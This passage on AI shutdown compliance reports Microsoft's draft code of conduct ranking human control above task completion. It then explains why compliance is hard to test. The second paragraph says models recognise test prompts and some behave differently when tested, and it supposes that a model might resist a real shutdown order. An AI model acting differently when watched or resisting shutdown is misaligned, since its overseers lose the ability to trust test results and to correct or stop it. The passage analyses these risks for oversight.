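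Some developers are writing acceptance of shutdown into their rules. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. According to THE Journal, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Such rules formally settle who has authority, but they cannot guarantee that a trained model will comply, or that the person able to shut it down will know in time that something is wrong.

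Testing for compliance is also harder with an AI model than with a factory machine. An inspector who checks a power press at the start of a shift can assume that his leaving the room will not change how it behaves. AI models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, and some have behaved differently when they did. A model that shuts down every time in testing might therefore still resist a real order to shut down.
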